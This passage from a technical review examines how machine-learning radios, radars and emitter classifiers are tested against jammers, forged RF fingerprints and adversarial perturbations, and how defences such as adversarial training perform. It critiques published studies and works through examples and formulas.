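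The attack figures come from one layout and one channel model, with about a hundred idle slots in each test. They show that an attacker can learn a radio's behavior from its acknowledgements alone. The tests used a single channel, so they don't measure how much throughput a radio that can switch among many channels would lose to the attack.

### The Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, 2016–2019

DARPA's contest on the Colosseum emulator tested closed loops on a much larger scale, with real radios and several teams in the same band. According to DARPA, the aim was for radios to develop shared strategies for using spectrum instead of having frequencies reserved in advance. Between formal events, teams could practise against one another on the emulator (Coleman, 2019).

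Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), the final report of the third-placed team, Zylinium, explains the rules. Five teams of ten radios shared the band in each match. Each radio was given traffic to deliver, such as voice or data, within delay limits and at minimum rates. Teams earned points for each traffic flow that met its requirements for several seconds in a row. If any team scored below a set threshold, every team received the lowest team's score. With a threshold of 20 and scores of 40, 30, 25, 22 and 12, all five teams would get 12. If the lowest-scoring team reached 20, each team would keep its own score.

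Teams also exchanged messages over a separate channel. According to *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction* (2020), a paper by another competitor, these messages reported each network's spectrum use, positions and transmit power. The paper argues that the threshold prevented teams from winning by greed alone. Zylinium's report agrees about the early rounds but describes a different incentive in the final, where points depended on a team's rank in each match. A team that crowded out all the others would at worst force a draw, while a cooperative team could finish last. Zylinium blames its third place largely on realising too late how aggressive the others would be.

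Deliberate hostility had a smaller role. Yim, McKeever and Barcklow (2019), in *Incumbent Radio Systems in the DARPA SC2 Test Bed*, describe the equipment that the organisers added to the scenarios:

- Passive receivers penalised teams whose combined interference exceeded a limit. After a violation the limit became stricter, and teams had to stay below it for a set time before they could score fully again.
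- Simulated radars transmitted in a repeating pattern that the organisers didn't disclose. Teams could use the gaps if they worked out the pattern.
- Jammers sent tones, bands of noise or randomly modulated signals. They could stay still, sweep across the band or switch modes pseudo-randomly, and they gave the teams no information about themselves.

The jammers had no receivers, so they could not observe or learn from a team's radios. The contest therefore tested whether radios could detect and avoid unannounced jamming, but not whether they could handle a jammer that responded to them. Other teams were the closest thing to adaptive opponents, and for most of the tournament the rules penalised excessive harm to other teams.

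RCR Wireless reported that six of the fifteen teams met the standard for a prize in the second preliminary event, where one scenario had ten-radio networks carrying a military squad's voice and data. DARPA (2019) announced that GatorWings, a team from the University of Florida, had won the final and its $2 million prize. *DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge $2 Million Dollar Championship Video* quotes programme manager Paul Tilghman as saying that competitors fitted 3.5 times more signals into the spectrum than is possible today and outperformed fixed allocations. These claims come from a closing speech rather than a measurement with a stated baseline. Embedded Intelligence Research reports "flawless" coexistence with the radars and passive receivers, but not with the jammers. Its radios also chose their actions partly through hand-written expert rules, so the results don't test learned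 models alone.

Adaptive radios that operate together can also fail in ways no one intended. IEEE Spectrum's *Radio Wrestlers Fight It Out at the DARPA Spectrum Challenge* describes a match at an earlier DARPA contest that one team opened by drawing its logo in the spectrogram. To the surprise of both teams, this somehow stopped the other team's radio from starting, although a tester would call the same signal an attack if a jammer used it.

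### Opponents that learn

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward in each situation. For a radio, the situation might be the recent state of the band, the action a choice of channel, and the reward 1 for each message that gets through. A standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$:

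$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\max_{a'}$ selects the action with the highest estimate there. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The example with channels A and B is the special case with a single situation and $\gamma = 0$. When $\gamma$ is above 0, a false reward also spreads to the estimates for earlier situations, because each estimate depends on the one after it. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, which lets it handle far more situations.

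An adversarial policy is a way of acting that an opponent has learned specifically to make one trained agent fail. Unlike a perturbation of a classifier's input, it uses only actions open to any participant, such as transmitting on a channel. The tester freezes the agent under test and trains the opponent in the simulator, rewarding it whenever the agent fails. Because the frozen agent doesn't change, it is part of the opponent's environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies.

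Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystander agents to defeat other agents without interacting with them directly. The bystanders reduced their targets' win rates by 87 to 96 per cent on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 80 and 40 per cent in two simulated driving scenarios. None of these tests involved radio, where the equivalent might be a transmitter that never jams its target but crowds it into a few poor channels. Training on one map took two million simulated games. An enemy couldn't run that many trials against a radio in service, so it would need a good copy. The radio's developers already have one, so they can use adversarial policies for testing more easily than an enemy could use them to attack.

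### Ten channels and one jammer

A small example shows why a test needs an opponent that learns. A radio chooses one of ten channels in each time slot, and a jammer blocks one. During training, the jammer repeatedly sweeps through channels 1 to 10 in order. The radio soon learns to step through the channels in the same order, five ahead of the jammer, so it is never jammed and scores 100 per cent.

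Through training, the radio learned to avoid the sweeping jammer reliably by following a predictable cycle of channels. A second jammer watches one full cycle, then predicts the next channel and blocks it, so the radio loses every slot.

Suppose instead that the radio picks each channel at random with probability 1/10, using a secret sequence that its receiver shares. If the jammer has to choose in advance and blocks channel $j$ with probability $p_j$, the chance that the two coincide is

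$$\sum_{j=1}^{10} p_j \times \tfrac{1}{10} = \tfrac{1}{10},$$

because the $p_j$ add up to 1. The radio succeeds 90 per cent of the time whatever the jammer does. No other strategy guarantees more. If the radio uses some channel with a probability above 1/10, the jammer can stay there and push the success rate below 90 per cent.

| Radio | Sweeping jammer | Jammer fixed on one channel | Jammer that predicts the pattern |
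|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern learned against the sweep | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Uniformly random hopping | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In a test with only the sweeping jammer, the radio with the fixed pattern would rank first. The guarantee for random hopping assumes that all channels are equally good and that the jammer can't find the radio partway through a slot. A jammer that blocks three channels at once lowers the figure to 70 per cent.

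These tests should include simple rules for comparison, even when nobody is attacking. In *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026), a study of learning radars that share a band without communicating, a simple hand-written rule earned the highest average reward in every test with a single radar, though the learning methods came close. *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Cognitive Radio Applications* (2024) compared several learning algorithms in a simulator and found that each faltered in some scenario. One, a deep Q-network (DQN), learned a nearly optimal policy but still occasionally collided with radios that followed a fixed hopping pattern.

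### A radar that models its jammer

The ten-channel radio could do better than 90 per cent against a jammer with a predictable pattern if it learned that pattern. Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with a simulated radar in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*. Each radar pulse has four sub-pulses, each sent on one of three frequencies, which gives 3⁴, or 81, possible pulses. The jammer is on the target, 100 kilometres away, so the radar can't avoid it by pointing its antenna elsewhere.

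The simulator, written in MATLAB, generates the radar's waveform, the echo and the jamming. It weakens them with distance, adds noise, and passes the sum through a radar receiver's filters. The algorithms learn from the resulting ratio of signal to interference plus noise. Simulating the signals is more realistic than marking each slot as "jammed" or "clear", but they travel through empty space, with no terrain to reflect them. The researchers have published the code, so others could add terrain.

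They tested three jammers:

- a stationary jammer, which picks at random among three fixed frequency sequences;
- a smeared-spectrum jammer, which copies frequencies from set positions in the radar's last two pulses;
- a smart noise jammer, which jams the most common recent frequency 70 per cent of the time and the second most common 30 per cent of the time.

The first of the two new algorithms, action modelling, records which frequencies the jammer used and calculates what each of the 81 pulses would have scored against them. The second, opponent modelling, also counts the jammer's responses to each recent history and uses the counts to predict its next move. The baselines were Exp3, a classical algorithm that learns only from the score of the pulse it sent, and a DQN. The table gives the approximate number of pulses each algorithm needed to reach a steady ratio of 3 dB, averaged over 1,000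 trials.

| Jammer | Exp3 | DQN | Action modelling | Opponent modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 9,000 | 40,000 | 1,500 | 8 |
| Smeared-spectrum | not reached | 200,000 | not reached | 1,200 |
| Smart noise | not reached | 1,200,000 | not reached | 2,200 |

At the radar's rate of 1,000 pulses a second, opponent modelling took about 2 seconds against the smart noise jammer, while the DQN took 20 minutes, long enough for an aircraft to have moved far away.

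However, the jammers were easy to beat. The stationary one never uses the third frequency, so a radar that stays there is safe. A radar that cycled through the three frequencies, using one for each whole pulse, would always escape the smeared-spectrum jammer, which would be copying the two frequencies the radar had just left. It would also escape the smart noise jammer if that jammer counts only the radar's own pulses. This fixed rotation should have been among the baselines, although it would fail completely against a jammer that predicted it, as the fixed pattern did in the ten-channel example.

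None of the three simulated jammers learns. Each follows a fixed rule based on a short history, which is what opponent modelling assumes. A harder test would freeze the trained radar and train a jammer against it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that used fictitious self-play, in which the two sides train together and each learns to beat the average of the other's past strategies. In the ten-channel game, that process pushes both sides towards choosing at random.

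#### Regret

The study also measures regret, the loss an algorithm suffers compared with the best strategy chosen in hindsight. Static regret makes the comparison with the best fixed strategy:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_n(x_n) - \sum_{n=1}^{N} f_n(x^*)\right].$$

Here $N$ is the number of pulses, $x_n$ is the radar's strategy for pulse $n$, $f_n$ is the loss from using a strategy against the jammer's action at that pulse, and $x^*$ is the single strategy with the lowest total loss. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. Universal regret lets the comparison strategy change with every pulse.

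In the ten-channel game, a sweeping jammer hits each channel 10 times in 100 slots. A radio that stays on one channel loses 10 slots, and one that follows the best sequence of channels loses none. A radio that loses 15 slots has a static regret of 5, measured against the best fixed channel, and a universal regret of 15, measured against the best sequence. A radio can have low static regret even when it does poorly against a jammer with an obvious pattern, so Liu and colleagues prefer universal regret for the two jammers that respond to the radar.

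Static regret has another weakness against a jammer of that kind. It scores the fixed strategy against the jammer's recorded moves, but the jammer chose those moves in response to the radar's actual pulses. If the radar had stayed on one frequency, the jammer would have followed it there, so the fixed strategy may score well only because the radar didn't use it.

For opponent modelling, Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on universal regret of

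$$2\sqrt{(\sigma^2+1)\,N\,|\mathcal{H}|\,\log|\mathcal{A}_R|},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the error in the radar's power estimates, $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of possible histories and $|\mathcal{A}_R|$ is the number of possible pulses, here 81. If the jammer also has at least 81 options, there are at least 81⁴, or 43 million, histories of two pulses. The cost of a pulse never exceeds 1, so the limit is uninformative until it falls below $N$. Even with perfect power estimates, that takes about 760 million pulses, nearly nine days of continuous transmission. The algorithm learned in seconds because it met only a tiny share of those histories. The evidence that it works in a useful time is the simulation, not the proof.

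### How fast the jammer reacts

Random hopping keeps its 90 per cent only if the jammer can't find the radio before the hop ends. If the jammer takes time $\tau$ to detect the signal, compute a response, retune and reach the receiver, it can spoil a fraction $1-\tau/T$ of a hop of length $T$. Sagduyu and colleagues measured 0.31 milliseconds for one decision by their transmitter's network on a small embedded graphics processor, and they expect the attacker's network to take about as long. If the path through the jammer is 10 kilometres longer than the direct one, that adds 0.03 milliseconds. If detection and retuning took no time, such a jammer could spoil about two thirds of a 1-millisecond hop but none of a 0.3-millisecond hop.

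The same delay also limits their poisoning attack. The attacker's network uses the power reading from the current slot, so the attacker has to measure, compute and transmit within a single sensing period. If sensing takes a tenth of the slot, the slot must last more than 3.1 milliseconds. A faster processor would lower that minimum, but a simulation that advances one slot at a time doesn't enforce it.

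The radar study doesn't test the fast jammer that Liu and colleagues give as a reason for hopping within a pulse. They assume that jamming starts "immediately" when the pulse arrives, and they cite work in which jammers identify a radar's frequency within tens of nanoseconds. A jammer that needed only 50 nanoseconds could follow the radar from one 3-microsecond sub-pulse to the next and cover 98 per cent of each, so changing frequency would hardly help. Real jammers also need time to retune and may have to stop transmitting to listen, which could make them slow enough for the radar's strategy to matter. The simulated jammers instead choose their frequencies from earlier pulses, which is realistic in itself because the millisecond between pulses leaves time for a 0.31-millisecond decision.

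The defender's reaction time needs the same scrutiny, because a simulated radio can often change channel between slots without losing any time. Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026) measured this time on a small wheeled robot with a Wi-Fi link in *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming*. A jammer sent a fixed tone for five seconds while a learned detector watched the band. The robot kept connections open in two frequency bands, so it could switch without logging in again, and it recovered in 141 milliseconds on average. This reduced its steering error by 78.9 per cent compared with reconnecting through software. The jammer never changed frequency, and Barajas and colleagues acknowledge that a jammer that could follow the link might defeat the method. If such a jammer needed 5 milliseconds to find the new band each time, the link would work for 5 milliseconds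 out of every 146, or about 3 per cent of the time.

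## Tests with deceptive emitters

A jammer works by stopping a message. A deceptive emitter, meaning a transmitter whose signal is meant to pass for something it isn't, works only if its signal arrives intact and the receiver gives it the wrong name. Testers use three separate tests here, which are easiest to picture with a warship whose classifier has to name every emitter along a coast:

- In an imitation test, a transmitter copies one particular known transmitter, such as the radio of a friendly patrol boat, including small flaws in its hardware.
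- In an alteration test, a missile battery's radar changes its signal slightly so that the classifier assigns it to another type. The radar still has to find aircraft with the changed signal.
- In an unfamiliar-emitter test, a radar of a type missing from the training data switches on. Its operators may not be trying to deceive anyone.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a classifier tells two radios apart only by how far each one's carrier frequency is from its nominal value. Radio A is 3 kilohertz too high and radio B is 2 kilohertz too low. The simplest classifier labels a signal as the radio with the closest offset. A stricter one labels it "unknown" unless its offset is within 1 kilohertz of a known radio's.

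| Signal | Measured gap | Nearest radio | Within 1 kilohertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar radio | +9.0 kHz | A | unknown |
| Radio B, altered | +0.6 kHz | A | unknown |
| Impostor copying A | +3.0 kHz | A | A |
| The real A on a hot day | +4.2 kHz | A | unknown |

The stricter rule rejects the unfamiliar radio and the altered one, but it accepts the impostor, whose measurement is exactly right. It also rejects the real radio A when heat shifts its frequency. A neural network uses hundreds of numbers instead of one, so an attacker has many more ways to move a signal into the accepted range with small changes.

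### Fingerprints left by radio hardware

The frequency gap in this example is a genuine radio-frequency fingerprint, a trace that imperfect hardware leaves in a signal. Two radios of the same model contain slightly different oscillators, so their carriers can differ by a few kilohertz. A radio may also amplify I a little more than Q, so that samples that should lie on a circle form an ellipse, and a small constant voltage can move the centre away from zero. Amplifiers flatten the strongest peaks. These distortions do not disturb the message, but a network can learn to identify a device from them.

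Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, attacked three types of neural network that identify LoRa devices, which are low-power radios that send small amounts of data over long distances. They recorded two groups of ten devices in an office over five months, with the receiver two metres away. Without an attack, all three types identified the right device more than 92 per cent of the time on recordings from several days.

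Each network receives a spectrogram that software has processed to remove the effects of the channel. The team added its perturbations to this stored spectrogram and did not transmit any signals.

With full access to one network, the team made it attribute 98.9 per cent of packets to a device of their choice, using a perturbation with about a third of the signal's power. With a perturbation 30 dB below the signal, an attack designed to cause any misidentification cut accuracy from 97.6 to 5.2 per cent, but one designed to make the network name a particular device succeeded with only 21.3 per cent of packets. That last figure overstates the attack's success because it includes packets that the chosen device really sent, which would be a tenth of the total if all ten devices sent equally often.

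In a more realistic trial, the attacker had to design its perturbation using the other group of devices and a different type of network. It also had to detect each packet before interfering, so the perturbation missed the beginning of the packet. A single universal perturbation still made the network misidentify 81.7 per cent of packets (the paper's conclusion gives 80.5), whereas noise of the same power caused almost no errors.

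That figure counts any misidentification as a success. In other tests by Ma and colleagues, the success rate of strong universal perturbations levelled off at 90 per cent because the network attributed every packet to the same device, which had sent a tenth of them. The attacker did not choose that device. All the packets came from devices on the network's list, so the tests show that one listed device can pass for another, but not that an unlisted radio could pass for a listed one.

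Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, tested an outside impostor that used its own radio. Many earlier impostors had recorded a device's signal and sent it again, but the copying radio adds its own flaws, which spoil the fingerprint, and the impostor can only repeat an old message.

The new attack measures a device's flaws and builds a signal that contains them. A small neural network estimates eight flaws from a recording, including the frequency offset and the imbalance between the I and Q components. Because the true values aren't available for training, the researchers feed the network's estimates to a program that generates a signal with those flaws, and train the network until the generated signal matches the recording. The attacker can then build the same flaws into any message. A refined version also adjusts the forged signal against a substitute classifier.

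The estimated flaws stayed nearly constant when the researchers changed the receiver, the frequency channel or the link (cable or radio). This makes a fingerprint useful for identification, but it also lets an attacker measure the fingerprint from somewhere else.

The targets were 31 Bluetooth development boards of the same model. In the first tests, the researchers fed forged signals directly into a classifier trained on 12 of the boards. The classifier attributed more than 97 per cent of the forged signals to the intended board, even when the attacker had no access to the classifier or its receiver. Random guessing would score 8 per cent. An older method, which adds a computed perturbation to a clean signal, reached about 63 per cent, but only with full access to the classifier. It also corrupted nearly 15 per cent of the message's bits.

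With all 31 boards on the list, the success rate fell to between 40 and 50 per cent. Some boards have such similar flaws that they are hard to tell apart, and a classifier with a long list also confuses genuine signals more often. Albousayri and Hamdaoui argue that an attacker content to pass for any listed board could easily compromise such a system. This test is weak evidence for that, because the classifier has no "unknown" answer and would attribute even random noise to one of the boards.

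The researchers then transmitted their forgeries from 1.5 metres away with a clear path, from 1.5 metres with a large metal reflector in between, and from 7 metres among many reflections. Success fell as the signal became weaker relative to the noise. Correcting for the flaws that the attacker's equipment added raised the success rate by up to 20 per cent, close to the results of direct injection. The paper gives the over-the-air rates only in graphs. Attacker and victim used the same model of radio, so the trial doesn't show how well the attack carries over to equipment of another make.

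The success of forgeries depended heavily on the form of the classifier's input. Forgeries worked well against classifiers that used raw I/Q samples and worst against those that used the phase derivative, which records how quickly the phase changes from one sample to the next. Of the inputs compared, the phase derivative also gave the best accuracy on genuine boards when conditions changed. But the refined attack was developed against a substitute classifier that used raw samples, and an attacker whose substitute used the same input as the target might do better.

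### Radar signals altered to mislead a classifier

An altered radar signal only has to pass for another type, so the attacker doesn't need to copy any particular device. In *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023) simulated three types of radar pulse: one that changes phase in a fixed pattern, one that hops between frequencies and one that sweeps across them. They converted each pulse into a spectrogram and classified the images with networks designed for photographs.

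The team's first attack changes the pixels of a picture that lacks the phase, so the attacker cannot turn the result into a signal to transmit. The second attack changes the complex numbers from which the software draws the picture. These still contain the phase, so the attacker can convert the altered numbers into a waveform.

The team computed each attack for a particular network, and it fooled that network on at least 80 per cent of signals. On four networks that the attacker couldn't access, the published rates average 63 per cent for the picture attack and 59 per cent for the waveform attack. However, if the three types were equally common, a network that gave every signal the same label would be wrong 66.7 per cent of the time, and 21 of these 40 rates lie within one point of that value. The perturbations may therefore be pushing the networks towards a single answer. That would still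 make the classifier useless, but an operator would probably notice that every radar had the same label.

The whole study took place in simulation. Ma and colleagues judged the altered signals by how closely they resembled the originals, and did not test whether a radar could still detect targets with them. They also did not compare the attack with random noise of the same strength.

### What matched filtering lets through

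A radar finds echoes by matched filtering, which compares everything it receives with a copy of the pulse it sent. For each possible delay $n$, it computes

$$y[n] = \sum_k x[k]\,s^*[k-n].$$

Here $x$ is the received signal, $s$ is the pulse, and the star reverses the angle of a complex number. One classic pulse, the 13-element Barker code, consists of plus and minus ones in this order:

$$+\;+\;+\;+\;+\;-\;-\;+\;+\;-\;+\;-\;+$$

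When an echo lines up with the copy, all 13 products equal 1 and the output is 13. At every other delay, the positive and negative products almost cancel, and the output is never larger than 1. For random noise as strong as the echo, the output is typically about $\sqrt{13}$, or 3.6. The filter therefore raises the ratio of echo power to noise power by a factor of 13, or 11 dB.

The radar's filter limits the signals a jammer can use to create a false aircraft. If the jammer sends a perfect copy of the pulse, the filter produces the same peak as it would for a real echo. If the jammer reverses three of the pulse's 13 signs to confuse a classifier, the peak falls from 13 to 7 and keeps only 29 per cent of its power. A signal unrelated to the pulse produces no clear peak, and transmitting it at higher power only raises the noise.

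Suppose the jammer adds a perturbation $\delta$ to a perfect copy. The output at the peak becomes

$$\sum_k |s[k]|^2 + \sum_k \delta[k]\,s^*[k].$$

The jammer can protect the peak by choosing a perturbation that keeps the second sum close to zero. The perturbation's power then appears at other delays, where it raises the noise floor around the false target. The jammer therefore has to fool the classifier without losing the peak or raising the noise enough to attract attention.

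A radar that alters its pulse to confuse an enemy's classifier has more freedom, because it can load the altered pulse into its own filter. But most changes to a Barker code produce larger outputs at the wrong delays, where a strong echo can hide a weak one.

*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates a jammer that faces this limit. The jammer targets a network that a cognitive radar, one that adapts to its surroundings, uses to recognise the kind of jamming it faces. The attack adds a perturbation to the jamming so that the network misclassifies it. To prepare for a real channel, the team varied the signal's timing, phase and noise while computing the perturbation.

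The team simulated ten kinds of jamming and trained nine networks on them. Each network classified clean signals with more than 98 per cent accuracy. The attack succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time on average against networks other than the one used to design it, compared with 56.7 per cent for the best earlier method. Transformers were harder to fool, with a success rate of 53 per cent when the attack was designed using convolutional networks and 43 per cent when it was designed using recurrent ones.

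Xing and colleagues tested how a simulated matched filter would process the altered signal for one kind of jamming, a group of false targets. The highest peak kept all its power, but the noise floor rose by 5.8 dB, nearly a factor of four. They consider this rise harmless because the radar's detector, which sets its threshold at a fixed ratio above the surrounding noise, can tolerate it.

That argument holds for strong false targets but not for weak ones, because the threshold rises with the noise. If the threshold is 13 dB above the noise, the radar detects a false target at 15 dB. After the noise rises by 5.8 dB, the same target is 9.2 dB above it, and the radar no longer detects it. A radar that monitors its own noise level could also treat a sudden fourfold rise as a warning.

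The attack also scored 100 per cent when the team shifted the signal's timing or rotated its phase. The test began with 256 examples chosen because the attack already worked on them, so this score shows only how many kept working. The average of 67.0 per cent is the better guide to how often the attack works against an unknown network.

No radio transmitted any of these signals. Xing and colleagues leave real hardware, reflections and the frequency spread caused by fast movement to future work. They also acknowledge that their method needs too much computation to respond within microseconds, as a real engagement may require.

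### Emitters absent from training

Like the basic modulation classifier, the classifiers in these four studies had no output for a signal outside their list of types. Such a classifier usually converts its scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent, by raising the number $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the first type a share of 94 per cent. That share only compares the listed types with one another. If an unfamiliar radar produces the same scores, the classifier labels it as the first type with the same apparent confidence.

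Open-set recognition lets a classifier label a signal "unknown". The simplest method rejects any signal whose largest share falls below a threshold, but this would not help in the example above, where the largest share was 94 per cent. Other methods measure how far a signal lies from the training examples of each type, much like the 1-kilohertz rule for radios A and B. The LoRa study by Ma and colleagues cites work from 2020 and 2021 on open-set transmitter identification, but its own networks had no "unknown" label.

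An open-set test produces two error rates: the share of unfamiliar emitters that receive a known name and the share of known emitters that the model rejects. A stricter threshold for accepting a match lowers the first and raises the second, so neither is very informative alone. The tester has to keep whole types of emitter out of both the training data and the data used to set the threshold. The choice of types also affects the results, because a new version of a familiar radar is much harder to reject than a signal that resembles none of the known emitters.

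Changing conditions make the task harder, because a poor recording of a familiar emitter can look like an unfamiliar one. Wu and colleagues tested their own method on sequences with missing and stray pulses, using six patterns of pulse interval. In the worst conditions, it correctly identified 85.0 per cent of sequences with a "wobulated" interval, 67.9 per cent with a constant interval and 59.1 per cent with a jittered interval. They explain that constant and jittered intervals are easy to confuse at high error rates. An open-set model with a tight threshold might reject such a damaged sequence as unknown.

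Accuracy improved when Wu and colleagues added a few unlabelled sequences from the new conditions to the training data, though in wartime this step would give an opponent a chance to poison that data. All ten emitters in these tests also appeared in the training data, so the results measure how well a model identifies known emitters from worse recordings, but not how often it would mistake a new emitter for a known one.

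### SCISRS and the search for mimicked signals

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up tests closer to the open-set problem in its programme Securing Compartmented Information with Smart Radio Systems (SCISRS). ODNI's *IARPA Announces Launch of SCISRS Program* (2021) gives the programme's purpose as finding radio signals that may point to an attempted data breach. The programme focused on protecting secret information rather than on battlefield radar, but a hidden transmitter in an office poses a similar recognition problem.

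IARPA's *Securing Compartmented Information with Smart Radio Systems* describes three phases of testing, each with its own kind of suspicious signal:

- signals designed to be hard to detect;
- ordinary signals altered to carry extra information, and signals that mimic ordinary ones;
- unintended emissions from equipment such as monitors and keyboards, which can leak what the equipment is processing.

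Nguyen, Laird and Gross (2023), in *Next-Generation Radio-Frequency Monitoring in Secure Environments*, explain that the altered and mimicked signals resemble known ones in frequency, bandwidth and pulse shape but can't be recognised using the usual protocols. A defender can therefore expose such a signal by trying to decode it. The forged Bluetooth messages of Albousayri and Hamdaoui would pass that check because they follow the protocol and copy the hardware's flaws. A system that did well in the second phase could still accept a forged fingerprint.

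The programme used two laboratories, one in the Pacific Northwest and one in the mid-Atlantic. Each contained a working network and ordinary office electronics, and nearby airports and radio stations supplied real background signals. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the test teams would secretly add suspicious signals, and the competing systems had to learn the normal background, control the receivers and find the added ones. This is a harder test than a fixed list of simulated signals, although the developers knew the general theme of each phase in advance.

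ExecutiveBiz's *IARPA Picks 5 Companies for Data Security Smart Radio Tech Research Contracts* lists the winners as A10 Systems, BAE Systems, Expedition Technology, JASR Systems and Northrop Grumman. BAE Systems (2022) put its contract at $14 million, and the company planned to build on its work for DARPA's Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems programme. Expedition Technology received more than $15 million, according to Purdue University (2021), one of its subcontractors. IARPA's programme page now lists only Expedition Technology, JASR Systems and Northrop Grumman, with no explanation of the change.

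The program was scheduled to run for 42 months from autumn 2021, and Nguyen and colleagues wrote before there were any results. IARPA's page gives no detection or false-alarm rates for any phase and refers readers to Google Scholar for publications. It therefore can't support a claim about how well the systems worked.

### When most alarms are false

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish signals that are merely unexpected from those that pose a threat. An employee who forgets a phone in a jacket pocket produces an unexpected signal but usually means no harm. Because harmless signals vastly outnumber hostile ones in most places, most alarms from even a good detector can be false.

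Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of deceptive emitters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones. The table compares two places, each with 100 deceptive emitters.

| | 10% of emitters deceive | 0.1% of emitters deceive |
|---|---|---|
| All emitters | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Deceptive emitters caught | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Honest emitters flagged | 18 of 900 | 1,998 of 99,900 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 84% | 4.5% |

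The detector is identical in both places. In general, if it catches a share $d$ of deceptive emitters and flags a share $f$ of honest ones, and a share $p$ of all emitters deceive, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

When deception is rare, catching more of it hardly changes the share of alarms that are right. Catching all 100 deceptive emitters in the second place would raise this share only from 4.5 to 4.8 per cent. Reducing false alarms would raise it far more. For half the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag only about one honest emitter in a thousand, instead of one in fifty.

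A second check on every flagged emitter would help if it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent. About 90 of the 100 deceptive emitters would fail both checks, along with about 40 honest ones, so 69 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two models that analyse the same recording are unlikely to make independent errors, because both may flag an honest radio with an unusual oscillator. Checking whether the message decodes or whether the signal comes from the right direction adds different evidence.

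If one alarm is enough to flag an emitter, repeated checks increase the share of honest emitters that are wrongly flagged. If errors are independent, a 2 per cent false-alarm rate per check would flag 64 per cent of honest emitters at least once in 50 checks. Test reports should therefore state whether false-alarm rates are per emitter, per packet or per hour of operation.

The mix of signals in a test also affects the result. If half the emitters in a laboratory trial are deceptive, 98 per cent of this detector's alarms will be correct, but in a harbour where one emitter in a thousand is deceptive, only 4.5 per cent will be. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate are easier to apply to other settings, but they also depend on the signals in the test. If an opponent used a form of deception that the detector caught only half the time, the share of correct alarms in the harbour would fall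 to 2.4 per cent.

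## Defences and how they are tested

Most of the classifiers attacked so far had only ordinary training. A defender can also train the model on signals altered by attacks, clean each signal before classifying it, reject signals that look altered, or classify many noisy copies of a signal and use the most common result. All of these defences reduce accuracy on unaltered signals, add computing time, or do both. How well they appear to work depends heavily on how hard the testers tried to break them.

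### Training on attacked signals

Adversarial training adds perturbed signals to the training set with their correct labels. The software looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ training signals, $y_i$ its correct label, $\delta_i$ the perturbation added to it and $L$ the classifier's error. The condition under "max" limits the change in each number in the signal to at most $\varepsilon$. The inner step finds a damaging perturbation, and the outer step adjusts the weights to withstand it. Perturbations become outdated as the weights change, so the software has to compute new ones throughout training. If each perturbation takes seven gradient steps, training takes roughly eight times as long.

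In *SafeAMC*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) tested adversarial training on a deep network that classifies the 24 modulation schemes of RadioML 2018.01A. Against a perturbation 20 dB below the signal, the training raised accuracy from 17.7 to 32.5 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on clean signals from 60.8 to 36.1 per cent. All these scores are low partly because the dataset includes signals buried in noise a hundred times stronger. If every signal matters equally, the training improves overall accuracy only when an opponent attacks more than about 63 per cent of them. This calculation undervalues the defence, since an opponent will pick the signals that matter most.

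Those figures come from perturbations added directly at the classifier's input. Maroto and colleagues also tested adding noise after the perturbation, as happens in a real receiver. The noise weakened the attack on the ordinary network, raising its score to 25.1 per cent, but hardly changed the defended network's score of 32.8 per cent. The advantage of adversarial training therefore shrank from about 15 points to 8.

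Training against a stronger attack did not reliably help. When the team raised the training perturbation to 15 dB below the signal, the deep network did slightly worse even against attacks of that strength, though a smaller network improved. In another experiment, an adversarially trained network could no longer distinguish a 16-point grid from a 64-point one. The researchers suspect that the perturbation was large enough to turn one scheme into the other, in which case the network was being trained to give an answer it could no longer get from the signal.

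Noisy signals raise a similar problem without any attacker. A very noisy recording of one modulation scheme may look more like another, but its training label still gives the first a probability of 1. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification*, replaced these labels with a probability for each scheme. They generated the signals themselves, so they knew the noise level and could calculate how likely each scheme was to have produced a given recording. The trained classifier works without this information.

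| Training | Accuracy on clean signals | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.9% | 19.5% |
| Ordinary, with probability labels | 86.6% | 27.3% |
| Adversarial | 57.4% | 54.7% |
| Adversarial, with probability labels | 67.0% | 59.4% |

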